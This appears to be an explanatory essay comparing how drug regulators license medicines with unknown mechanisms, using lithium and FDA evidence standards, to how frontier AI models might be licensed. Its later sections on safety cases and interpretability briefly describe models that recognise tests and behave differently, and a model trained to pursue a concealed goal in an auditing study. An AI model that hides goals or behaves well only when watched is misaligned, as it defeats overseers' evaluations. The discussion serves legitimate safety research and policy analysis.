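# Licensing Technologies Whose Workings Are Uncertain: Evidence Before and After Release, from Medicines to Frontier AI

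## Approving a product without knowing how it works

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a government regulator judges whether it works and whether its harms are acceptable. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does not require an explanation of how the medicine works. For many approved drugs, researchers only partly know the mechanism of action (the chain of causes that produces a product's effect), and for some they hardly know it at all. Governments face a related decision about the most capable AI models, which even their developers cannot fully explain. Medicine regulators have had decades to work out what evidence can substitute for an explanation, and they have made some instructive mistakes.

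For example, FDA first approved lithium in 1970, and doctors use it to treat bipolar I disorder, an illness that brings episodes of mania. The label from RemedyRepack (2026), a company that repackages medicines, covers dosing, blood tests and the treatment of poisoning at length, but its subsection on mechanism is one sentence: "The mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown."

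The rule set out in FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) requires a product's label to summarise what is established about its mechanism at every level where it is known, from the cell to the whole body. If the manufacturer does not know the mechanism behind the clinical effect, it must state this on the label. The label may not include speculative claims about untested mechanisms, because these can mislead doctors. An older version of the regulation, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), has much the same requirements.

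A medicine can be approved without a known mechanism because the approval standard does not require one. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for working out how drugs act, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose mechanism remains unclear. Knowing the mechanism still helps, because it may let a company shorten or skip the middle phase of human testing.

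Estimates of how many approved drugs have unknown workings depend on what counts as knowing how a drug works. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) cited reports that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on) and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. They then predicted targets by computer and found that earlier literature already confirmed most of the predictions, which left only 13 FDA-approved drugs with unknown targets.

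The 7% was therefore probably much too high. But identifying a drug's target explains only the first step in how it works. In *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, Sadri reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and concluded that only 9.4% of small-molecule drugs came out of tests against a chosen target. Sadri argues that the benefit of even these drugs depends on many effects away from the named target. If a drug counts as explained only when someone can trace the path from the molecule to the patient's recovery, the share of unexplained drugs is probably well above 18%.

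### What a controlled comparison establishes

FDA can approve a product without knowing its mechanism because an experiment can show that the product has an effect without showing how. The lithium label describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 81 patients aged 7 to 17 with acute manic or mixed episodes to lithium or a placebo, an inactive lookalike. Two patients received lithium for every one who received placebo. This is a randomised controlled trial, and the placebo patients are its control group. The endpoint, the outcome the researchers chose to measure, was the change in a mania severity score over eight weeks.

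The average score fell by 12.9 points on lithium and by 7.3 points on placebo. Someone who had watched only the lithium patients would have credited the drug with all 12.9 points, though the comparison supports a difference of only 5.6. Patients improve for many reasons, including an episode ending on its own, and a control group shows how much improvement to expect without the drug.

The random assignment matters as much as the placebo. If doctors had chosen who got lithium, they might have given it to the sickest children, or to those with the most attentive parents, and nobody could have separated the drug's effect from the effects of those differences. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured.

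A little notation makes the logic plain. Let Y₁ be the change in score that a patient would have on lithium, and Y₀ the change that the same patient would have on placebo. The average effect of the drug is

mean(Y₁) − mean(Y₀).

Each patient took either lithium or placebo, so we can observe only Y₁ or Y₀ for that patient. But because patients were assigned at random, the averages of the lithium and placebo groups are unbiased estimates of mean(Y₁) and mean(Y₀) for all 81 patients. The difference between the two group averages estimates lithium's average effect, and the calculation uses no theory of what lithium does in the brain.

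Luck can still mislead. With so few patients, the draw might have put more of the children who were about to recover into the lithium group. Statisticians deal with this in two connected ways:

- A result is statistically significant, by the usual convention, if a difference at least that large would turn up in fewer than one in twenty such trials of a drug that does nothing.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials.

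In the lithium trial, the estimated difference was −5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to −0.5. The result is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but it is rather imprecise. The data are compatible with a large benefit and with one so small that a family might not notice it.

The researchers then ran a second comparison in reverse, assigning 31 young patients who were stable on lithium either to stay on it or to switch to placebo. Over 28 weeks, 7 of the 17 who continued lithium dropped out for any reason, against 11 of the 14 who switched. The hazard ratio was 0.28, meaning that at any given time the lithium patients were dropping out at a little over a quarter of the rate of the others. The groups were very small and dropping out is not the same as relapsing, but the result agrees with that of the first comparison, which had a different design.

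Trials also record adverse events, which are any unwanted medical occurrences in people taking a product, whether or not the product caused them. Comparing how often these events happen in each group helps separate the drug's harms from the illnesses and accidents that would have happened anyway.

A plausible mechanism is no substitute for evidence that a drug works. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a hypothetical first-in-class Alzheimer's drug that acts through a pathway that looks convincing in a model but that nobody has shown to alter the disease. It contrasts this drug with biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biologic medicines. For some biosimilars, laboratory comparison with the original is so exact that another trial in patients would add little. The Center's conclusion that FDA should match the evidence it requires to the remaining uncertainty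 seems right. It also explains why knowing a drug's mechanism sometimes lets a company skip a trial but often doesn't.

### What is lost without a mechanism

A trial result applies directly only to the kinds of people, doses and conditions tested. Knowing how a drug works would give grounds for extending the result to others. Those grounds are missing for several gaps in the evidence on lithium's label. Researchers have not established that lithium is safe and effective in children under seven with bipolar disorder. Studies of lithium tablets included too few people aged 65 and over to determine whether they respond differently from younger people. Nobody has run long-term animal studies to see whether lithium causes cancer.

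Partial knowledge can fill some of these gaps. Lithium leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, so it accumulates in people whose kidneys are weak. The label therefore advises starting with a low dose in older patients, whose kidneys often work less well, increasing the dose slowly in anyone with moderate impairment, and avoiding the drug in severe impairment. These precautions require only an account of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, which is much easier to establish than a theory of mania.

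Dose is a greater concern. Doctors treating acute mania with lithium aim for a blood concentration of 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre, and toxic concentrations begin at about 1.5. Above 3, patients may progress to seizures, coma and irreversible brain damage. Evidence that lithium helps at one concentration is therefore no reason to expect it to help more at a slightly higher one. The same problem arises when lithium is combined with other drugs. The label warns that taking it with certain antidepressants and painkillers can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction, and that many other drugs can interact with it. A regulator could try to predict such interactions if it fully understood how lithium works. Without that understanding, it has to rely more heavily on further studies and on reports from patients who have already been harmed.

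Regulation may itself help people learn how products work. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports an argument by Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, that people knew little about how drugs worked until there was an agency that pushed companies to research them. On this view, it would be a mistake to wait until a technology is understood before setting up a system to approve it. The argument is plausible for medicines in general, but regulation does not always lead to an explanation. Lithium's mechanism is still unknown more than fifty years after the drug was approved.

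### Tests, conditions and surveillance

Regulators compensate for not knowing how a product works with three layers of evidence and control. The first is testing before release. Without a known mechanism, nobody can deduce that a product works, so someone has to try it and compare the results. Trials also reveal common harms, at least those that appear during the weeks or months the trials last.

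Because those trials are narrow, conditions on release are meant to keep use close to the range the evidence covers. For lithium, the conditions include a minimum age, a check of kidney and thyroid function before treatment, a blood test after three days, and access to a laboratory that can measure lithium promptly. A condition can also require the company to keep gathering evidence, as when FDA approves a drug based on a stand-in measurement and requires further trials. These conditions restrict actual use fairly loosely, though, because US doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for purposes that FDA never reviewed.

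Surveillance after release is meant to detect harms that the tests could not have picked up: rare harms, slow ones, and harms to kinds of people the trials left out. Only 53 young people took lithium in the eight-week trial. It would most likely have missed a harm that affects one patient in a thousand, and it was too short to reveal one that takes ten years to develop.

These layers are poor substitutes for one another. The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator is strongest before a product reaches the market, because the company cannot sell without its consent. It adds that the FDA's ability to act, and its record of acting successfully, decline afterwards. A regulator that does too little early testing in the hope of catching problems later will have to deal with them when it has less power.

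### The disasters behind the US rules

This system grew out of catastrophes. Congress passed a law on biological products in 1902 and a general food and drug act in 1906 (Food and Drug Law Institute [FDLI], 2020), but neither required companies to show that an ordinary drug was safe before selling it. In 1937 a US company sold an elixir of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to submit evidence of safety to FDA before marketing a new drug. Sulfanilamide itself was a useful medicine, and a simple toxicity test in animals would have revealed the danger of the solvent without any insight into its mechanism.

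Thalidomide led to the next change in US drug law. From 1957, companies in West Germany and many other countries sold it as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, in thousands of babies. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at FDA, held up the application and kept asking for better safety data. Although the problem with thalidomide was safety, the law Congress passed in response in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was safe and to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked. FDA also had to approve each application, whereas under the 1938 act an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time.

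Both laws put the burden of proof on the company and moved it to before the product was sold, but neither required the proof to include an explanation of how the product worked.

### What is uncertain about a frontier AI model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best available performance. Uncertainty about how such a model produces its effects has two parts.

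One source of uncertainty lies inside the AI model. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts an enormous number of internal numerical values until the outputs score well against the training objective, rather than writing the model's behaviour as rules. A developer can print out every value and still be unable to tell how the model will respond to a request unlike any in its tests. A pharmacologist who knows the exact structure of a lithium salt but not why it calms mania is in a somewhat similar position.

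Harm from an AI model also depends on things outside the model. It usually takes a user with some purpose, tools such as web access or the ability to run code, and other systems for the model to act on. Brundage and colleagues stress that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and company governance, not from models alone. The harm from lithium also depends on its surroundings, including the patient's kidneys and other prescriptions. But patients do not usually try to harm strangers with their lithium, whereas deliberate misuse is the first of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover. A drug locked in a company's warehouse does no harm, but they add that a model can do harm even if its developer never offers it to outside users.

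The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications of AI, where evaluators can check safety and effectiveness for a stated use. It doubts that testing can identify in advance all the possible harms of the underlying general-purpose model.

### FDA officials on unexplained models

FDA staff have compared drugs whose workings are unexplained with AI whose workings are unexplained. They were discussing AI in medicine and drug development, such as a model whose output supports a company's application, not the public release of frontier models. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, told Congress in 2024 that regulators do not have to know how AI in medicine works but must make very sure that it does work, according to *The Aspirin Test For AI?* in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

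Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem* describes a later meeting where an FDA official in the audience developed the comparison, using SSRI antidepressants as her example. Researchers have firmly established that these drugs block the reuptake of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, but she said "We have no clue" how that relieves depression or anxiety. She also objected to treating explanation as all or nothing, since people usually understand some things about a model and not others.

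Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at FDA's centre for drugs, told the meeting that the agency cares more about transparency than explainability. It wants to know what data a developer trained the model on and why the developer chose a particular technique, and how much it asks depends on the model's use and risk. Hussein Ezzeldin, from the centre for biologics, said an opaque model would be "a hard pill to swallow" if it were the only evidence in an application, but he counts agreement between its output and data from elsewhere as a kind of validation.

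According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*, Hilary Marston, FDA's chief medical officer, said a black box could be a problem because FDA reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application.

Her worry is only partly about mechanism. A reviewer can recalculate the lithium result from the patients' scores without a theory of mania, and could in principle rerun an opaque model too, given access to the model and its data. Being able to repeat an analysis in this way is close to what Fakhouri means by transparency. Ezzeldin's condition is harder to satisfy, and the antidepressant comparison depends on it. Doctors accept SSRIs without a full explanation of how they work because trials measured depression in patients who took them and in patients who did not. The same reasoning supports accepting an unexplained AI model only where someone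 has done comparable studies of the outcomes that matter.

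## How much proof to require before release

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), treats such evidence as necessary but not sufficient for approval. The agency must also judge that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

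An FDA regulation describes what makes an investigation adequate and well-controlled:

- a suitable control group
- a sound way of selecting patients and assigning them to treatment, such as randomisation
- precautions against bias, such as blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is taking the drug)
- a well-defined and reliable measure of how patients respond
- an adequate statistical analysis

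The control in a trial can be a placebo, a different dose, another drug, no treatment, or the records of earlier patients, though FDA accepts such records only under narrow conditions, such as an effect too large for bias to explain. Even a randomised, placebo-controlled trial might not count towards substantial evidence. FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. If the drug's side effects reveal who is taking it, patients who know they have the real drug may try harder.

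The statute uses the plural "investigations", and FDA generally took this to mean at least two. *Optimal Weighted Tests for Replication Studies and the 'Two-Trials Rule'* gives the usual form of the rule as two independent trials, each statistically significant at a one-sided level of 0.025. At that level, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial. In 1997 Congress allowed FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", meaning other data that support the trial's result.

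FDA has used this permission more and more. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study. Earlier research that Kaplan cites found that the share of approvals with two pivotal trials (the main trials on which an approval rests) fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017.

### The new default of 2026

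In February 2026 the head of FDA's biologics centre and the FDA commissioner announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for all new products. Prasad and Makary (2026) argued in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that requiring two trials suited a time when biologists understood much less. Companies now work out what a drug acts on, and trials can track the biochemical changes that should come before any benefit. They therefore saw a second trial as only one of several ways to make a result credible, and an expensive one, at an estimated $30 million to $150 million. Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Its mechanism was well established, and its effect was so large that the drug's arrival is visible in national death statistics.

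FDA may still require more trials than the default if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", if the trial measures an outcome that is short-term, unstable or a stand-in for the one that matters, or if the trial has some other weakness. Lithium would probably fall under this exception if it were new today, since nobody knows how it works and mania comes and goes on its own.

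The draft guidance that followed in June is stricter about mechanism than the article. Prasad and Makary listed "mechanistic science" among the ordinary kinds of confirmatory evidence. In the draft, FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other well-controlled trials, either of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. If a company has no such trials, its single trial must be highly persuasive. It should measure something like death or irreversible harm, give consistent results across outcomes and patient groups, and have little missing data. Early-phase studies may then be enough as confirmation. The draft mentions mechanistic evidence as possible confirmation in its discussion of flexibility, which depends on how severe and rare a disease is and whether other treatments exist.

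The draft also ties the statistical threshold to the prior probability, which is the chance, as judged before the trial, that the drug works. FDA warns that when this probability is low, for instance because the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood, the usual threshold of 0.025 may let through too many drugs that don't work. For some serious diseases, FDA may accept a looser threshold.

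FDA lists the June document as a draft that is not for implementation. FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) remains the final guidance on the subject, and the agency plans to withdraw it once the new version is final.

Prasad and Makary, who wrote the February article, have both left their posts. News of Prasad's departure came in March, and Makary resigned in May. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that Brenner, previously the agency's second-in-command, will be acting commissioner. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that she succeeds Kyle Diamantas, whose resignation takes effect on 4 December 2026. FDA published the June draft after Makary left, which suggests that the policy has some support in the agency beyond the two people who announced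 it.

### What a positive trial is worth

Prasad and Makary give the standard statistical case for two trials. If a drug does nothing, one trial produces a false positive 250 times in 10,000, and two independent trials both do so about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). But a regulator looking at a positive result also needs to know how many of the drugs that pass really work.

That depends on three quantities: the prior probability, the threshold, and the trial's power, which is the chance that a drug that works will pass. The share of positive results that are right is

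(prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold).

Suppose 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work, each go through one trial with a power of 0.9 and a significance threshold of 0.025. On average, 90 of the drugs that work will pass, as will 22.5 of the 900 that don't. So only 90 of the 112.5 positive results, or 80%, are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates work, the figure rises to 97%.

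| Candidates that work | Right after one positive trial | Right after two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 99.9% |

A second trial therefore adds a lot when most candidates don't work and rather little when half of them do. It also rejects more of the drugs that work, since only 81 of the 100 working drugs pass both trials, whereas 90 would have passed one.

This supports much of the case for the new default, provided that knowledge of mechanisms has raised the prior. If it hasn't, FDA would have to be much stricter. With a 10% prior, a single trial would need a significance threshold of about 0.003, roughly nine times as strict as usual, to be as reliable as an ordinary trial with a 50% prior.

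Makary has argued, in an interview covered by RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, that one trial can match the statistical power of two. He is right about chance errors, because a single trial slightly less than twice the usual size could use a significance threshold of 0.000625 and keep its power of 0.9. But a larger trial does not reduce bias. Suppose that one useless drug in twenty gets a trial whose design always makes the drug look good. If the prior probability that a drug works is 10%, a positive result from one trial is then correct only 58% of the time. A second positive trial with the same design raises this to just 64%, while one with a different design, without the flaw, raises it to 98%. FDA likewise says in the draft that two trials of different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

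The calculation also assumes that the company ran only the trials it presents. epocrates' *When two positive trials outweigh a dozen negatives* (2026) describes gepirone, an antidepressant that the FDA approved although only 2 of its 12 short-term trials were positive. A useless drug would pass two trials out of two about once in 1,600 attempts, but it would pass at least two out of twelve about 3.5% of the time. Antidepressant trials often fail even when the drug works, so this record doesn't prove that gepirone is useless. Still, the two-trial rule gave much less protection here than the 1-in-1,600 figure suggests.

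### What critics say

Much of the early criticism was about how FDA made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and said that a two-page opinion piece was no replacement for a detailed explanation (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the agency's drug centre, named the change as one of his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, the former commissioner, found the factors in the opinion piece reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial, but he hoped for more detail, much of which the June draft supplies.

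The stronger objection is that a single trial can mislead even when it looks sound. In 2022 FDA approved Relyvrio for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, based mainly on one trial in 137 patients. The drug's label stated that its mechanism was unknown. A later trial in 664 patients found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in 2024. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on chronic lung disease, accepts a single randomised trial only if it has a large effect, a narrow confidence interval and a low risk of bias. It notes that major trials exclude more than half of patients with the disease, so the results of one trial may be a poor guide to how the drug will work in the people who take it. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* raises a similar concern about conditions like diabetes, where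 a huge number of people would use a new drug.

Lega, Provencher and colleagues, in *Redefining Regulatory Proof*, describe the change as a move from replication to coherence as the test of proof. FDA is giving up a second trial that could contradict the first. A biological explanation that fits the first trial is a weaker test, particularly if the company put it together after choosing which data to present.

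Prasad and Makary answered some of these objections in advance. They pointed out that the FDA approved many drugs under the two-trial rule that later proved unsafe or ineffective, and that no number of trials helps if the comparison group gets outdated treatment or the company picks its analysis after seeing the data. They are right about design, as the calculation with a repeated flaw shows, but this is a reason to require better trials rather than fewer. They also said that reviewers could examine one trial more closely than two, a claim the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) calls "speculative at best".

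Critics also doubt that FDA will apply any standard consistently. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, notes that in March 2026 the agency approved a new use of leucovorin, a form of folate, based on published case reports and a literature review. Over roughly the same months, it turned away about 20 drugs for rare diseases. The 1997 law lets FDA accept one trial when it judges the data sufficient, but STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* reports that legal experts are unsure whether the agency can drop the two-trial standard altogether. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that the draft guidance might in effect make FDA justify asking for a second trial.

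### When a known cause stands in for a large trial

Some genetic diseases affect too few patients worldwide for even one ordinary trial. In November 2025 Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such cases. King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New "Plausible Mechanism Pathway"* (2025) describes the pathway as meant for single patients or very small groups. FDA issued draft guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The framework covers genome editing and RNA-based therapies for conditions with a known genetic cause.

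The case of KJ, a baby treated in Philadelphia in 2025, illustrates this reasoning. He was born without a working version of a liver enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood, where it can cause brain damage or death. He had inherited a different faulty copy of the enzyme's gene from each parent, and researchers built a gene editor to correct a single-letter error in one of them. After treatment, he could eat more protein, which the body partly turns into ammonia, while taking less ammonia-lowering medicine.

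Arnold & Porter list the elements that Prasad and Makary proposed as support for effectiveness, and they can be set against a case like KJ's:

1. Scientists understand the biology of the disease. Here a missing enzyme causes the build-up of ammonia.
2. The therapy acts on the underlying abnormality, in this case the faulty gene.
3. There is evidence that the therapy reached and changed its target. Direct proof would require a liver sample, which is risky to take from a sick infant.
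4. Records of untreated patients show what would otherwise have happened. Babies with the severe form of this disease do not recover by themselves.
5. The patient improves.

These elements provide much of the evidence that a control group would. When patients vary and some recover on their own, random assignment helps show what would have happened without treatment. If every untreated patient is known to decline, even one treated patient who improves is evidence that the therapy works. The prior probability that it works is also high, because it repairs the known cause of the disease.

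Few diseases are like this. Mania has no single known cause to repair, and many plausible theories of depression and Alzheimer's disease have led to drugs that failed in trials. The reasoning is also weaker evidence of safety than of benefit. Even if an editor corrects the right gene, it may alter other genes or harm the patient twenty years later. The FDA is still working out the details. The Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) reports that in November the agency issued further draft guidance on individualised genome editing, including how companies should manage these products after approval.

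### Does proof of a cause need a mechanism?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether statistics alone can ever establish a cause. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, such as a trial provides, and evidence that a mechanism connects them. The Russo-Williamson thesis, as it is now called, is appealing because each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the other. A correlation can come from a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the effect. A real mechanism can make no overall difference if another process in the body cancels it out.

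A deliberately absurd trial supports the thesis. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer for 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections. The prayers took place in 2000, but the patients had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Stays were significantly shorter in the prayer group. Hardly anyone concludes that prayer can shorten a hospital stay that has already ended, and the obvious reason is that no known mechanism could explain such an effect.

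Critics reply that doctors have often been right to act without knowing the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. He could not explain the drop in terms his colleagues accepted, and many rejected the practice. Many more mothers would have died if he had waited for germ theory. The philosopher Jeremy Howick adds that reasoning from mechanisms has a poor record. For decades experts advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep so that they would not choke on vomit. The reasoning was plausible, but babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly.

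Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not a description of it. Lithium then meets the requirement, because a good randomised trial rules out most other explanations and so is itself evidence that the drug is doing something. But on this reading the thesis requires little more than a good trial. If it instead requires scientists to know the mechanism, lithium and much of the rest of medicine would fail.

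The formula for positive trials settles most of the practical disagreement, because knowledge of mechanisms affects the prior. If the prior for backwards-acting prayer is one in a million, which seems generous, a positive trial with a power of 0.9 and the usual significance threshold would be correct about once in 28,000 times. For a drug whose mechanism is unknown but possible, the prior is merely low, and one or two more good trials can make up for it. So a regulator can approve a drug without a known mechanism, as the critics say, but require more statistical evidence, which is roughly what FDA now proposes.

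### Proof of benefit and proof of safety

A drug company must prove that its product helps, and the regulator then weighs the harms against that benefit. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI models would instead require the developer to show that releasing a model would be acceptably safe, but not that the model does any good.

A regulator that looks only at safety has a harder decision in one respect, because it has no benefit to set against the risk and must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. The FDA can approve a chemotherapy drug that makes patients very ill because a trial has shown that they live longer. An AI regulator could ask developers for evidence of benefit too, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and the people it harms may not be the people it helps. The victim of a cyberattack planned with an AI model may get nothing from the model, whereas a patient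 who takes lithium accepts its risks for the sake of his own health. For severe harms to outsiders, a fixed limit on risk therefore seems more defensible than relying only on weighing risk against benefit.

Drug trials protect the public mainly through the threshold for statistical significance, because the dangerous mistake is to approve a drug that does nothing. Missing 10% of the drugs that work is tolerable. A test for a dangerous capability, however, mainly needs to avoid misses. If it catches 90% of dangerous models, 10 out of every 100 get through, and a regulator that copied the conventions of drug trials would be accepting this without having considered it. A second, independent test that also catches 90% would cut the number to 1. But if a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently, both tests may fail together, just as two drug trials with the same flaw do.

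When an AI model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the capability, or the test may have missed it. The FDA has a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, which try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. If the two perform alike, both may have worked or neither may have. The FDA therefore relies on earlier trials in which the established drug clearly beat a placebo. The equivalent for AI would be to show that the same test detects the capability in a model known to have it.

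### What a safety case must argue

Several AI researchers and developers have proposed that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, the UK began requiring a safety case from every offshore operator. The operator, which knows the installation best, has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

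A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that offering a given model through a given service, with specified safeguards, will not significantly help amateurs attack power grids. The developer then sets out the ways that harm could occur, makes a narrower claim about each, and gives evidence for it. A good case also lists reasons the evidence might be wrong. The developer still has to argue that the tests cover the ways harm could occur, so test results alone are not a safety case.

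Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer can make:

- **Inability.** The model cannot cause the harm, even when skilled testers try to make it do so.
- **Control.** The model might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause the harm and get past the safeguards, but it would not do so.
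- **Deference.** AI advisers that are themselves credible judge the system to be safe.

Inability arguments are the most similar to drug trials, since they rest on observed performance and don't require an account of how the model works. They are also the first to fail as models improve. Control arguments can rest on observation too, if a team of testers plays the part of a hostile model and tries to defeat the safeguards. Trustworthiness is much harder to show by observation. A model that behaves well in every test might be trustworthy, or it might behave well because it has recognised the tests. Knowing what goes on inside the model would help a great deal in distinguishing these two cases.

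### Interpretability as confirmatory evidence

The June draft offers a useful standard for judging interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Under it, FDA may accept mechanistic evidence as confirmation if scientists understand both the disease and the drug's mechanism well and have shown that the drug directly targets the main driver of the disease. Even then, this evidence only supplements a trial. The equivalent for an AI model would be knowing which internal processes produce a dangerous behaviour, being able to read them reliably, and showing that changing them changes the behaviour.

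Researchers have met these conditions in small cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the developer Anthropic traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good causal evidence, like the evidence biologists get by switching off a gene. But the paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

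A harder test is whether interpretability can find a problem that researchers have hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. The result is encouraging, partly because the right answer was known in advance. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed, since searching the training data also helped. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

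Interpretability also contributed to the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations linked to the model's recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This meant that its good behaviour in ordinary tests was somewhat weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed, although the result did not show whether the model was safe or unsafe.

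Other results are discouraging. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Both methods read the model's internals, so the result doesn't show that interpretability fails in general, but it does show that a tool can produce convincing explanations and still be a poor detector.

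On this evidence, interpretability is better at raising doubts about a model than at removing them. One clear sign of a hidden goal would be a good reason to hold back a release, even if the method explains only a quarter of what the model does. Finding no such sign is much weaker evidence, because the goal could lie in the part the method doesn't explain. Interpretability results could therefore justify asking a developer for more tests, but not yet for fewer.

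## What tests before release can and cannot rule out

Nobody can yet explain a frontier model well enough to make testing unnecessary, so a decision to release one depends heavily on what tests can establish. Drug regulators face the same problem with a medicine whose mechanism is unknown. Their main test, the pivotal trial, is good for showing that a drug helps but much weaker for ruling out rare or delayed harm.

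### How a pivotal trial works without a mechanism

The designers of a pivotal trial make several choices before the first patient enrols, and most of these reduce the need for a theory of how the drug works.

Designing a drug trial starts with choosing what to compare the new drug with. Comparing it with a placebo shows whether it has any effect, while comparing it with the best existing treatment shows whether patients would gain by switching. If it would be wrong to leave patients untreated, everyone can receive standard treatment, with some randomly chosen to get the new drug as well.

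Random assignment works only if nobody can foresee it. A doctor who knew that the next patient would get placebo might hold back a very sick patient and enrol a healthier one, so a computer usually reveals each assignment only after the patient has joined. Analysts then normally count patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Patients who stop tend to differ from those who continue, so leaving them out would undo the balance that random assignment created.

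Blinding matters most when patients report the outcome themselves. In a trial published in 2002, the surgeon Bruce Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients with arthritic knees to keyhole surgery to wash out the joint, keyhole surgery to smooth the cartilage, or a sham operation in which the surgeon only cut the skin. Over two years, patients who had the real operations reported no less pain than those who had the sham, although there were plausible reasons to expect both operations to help.

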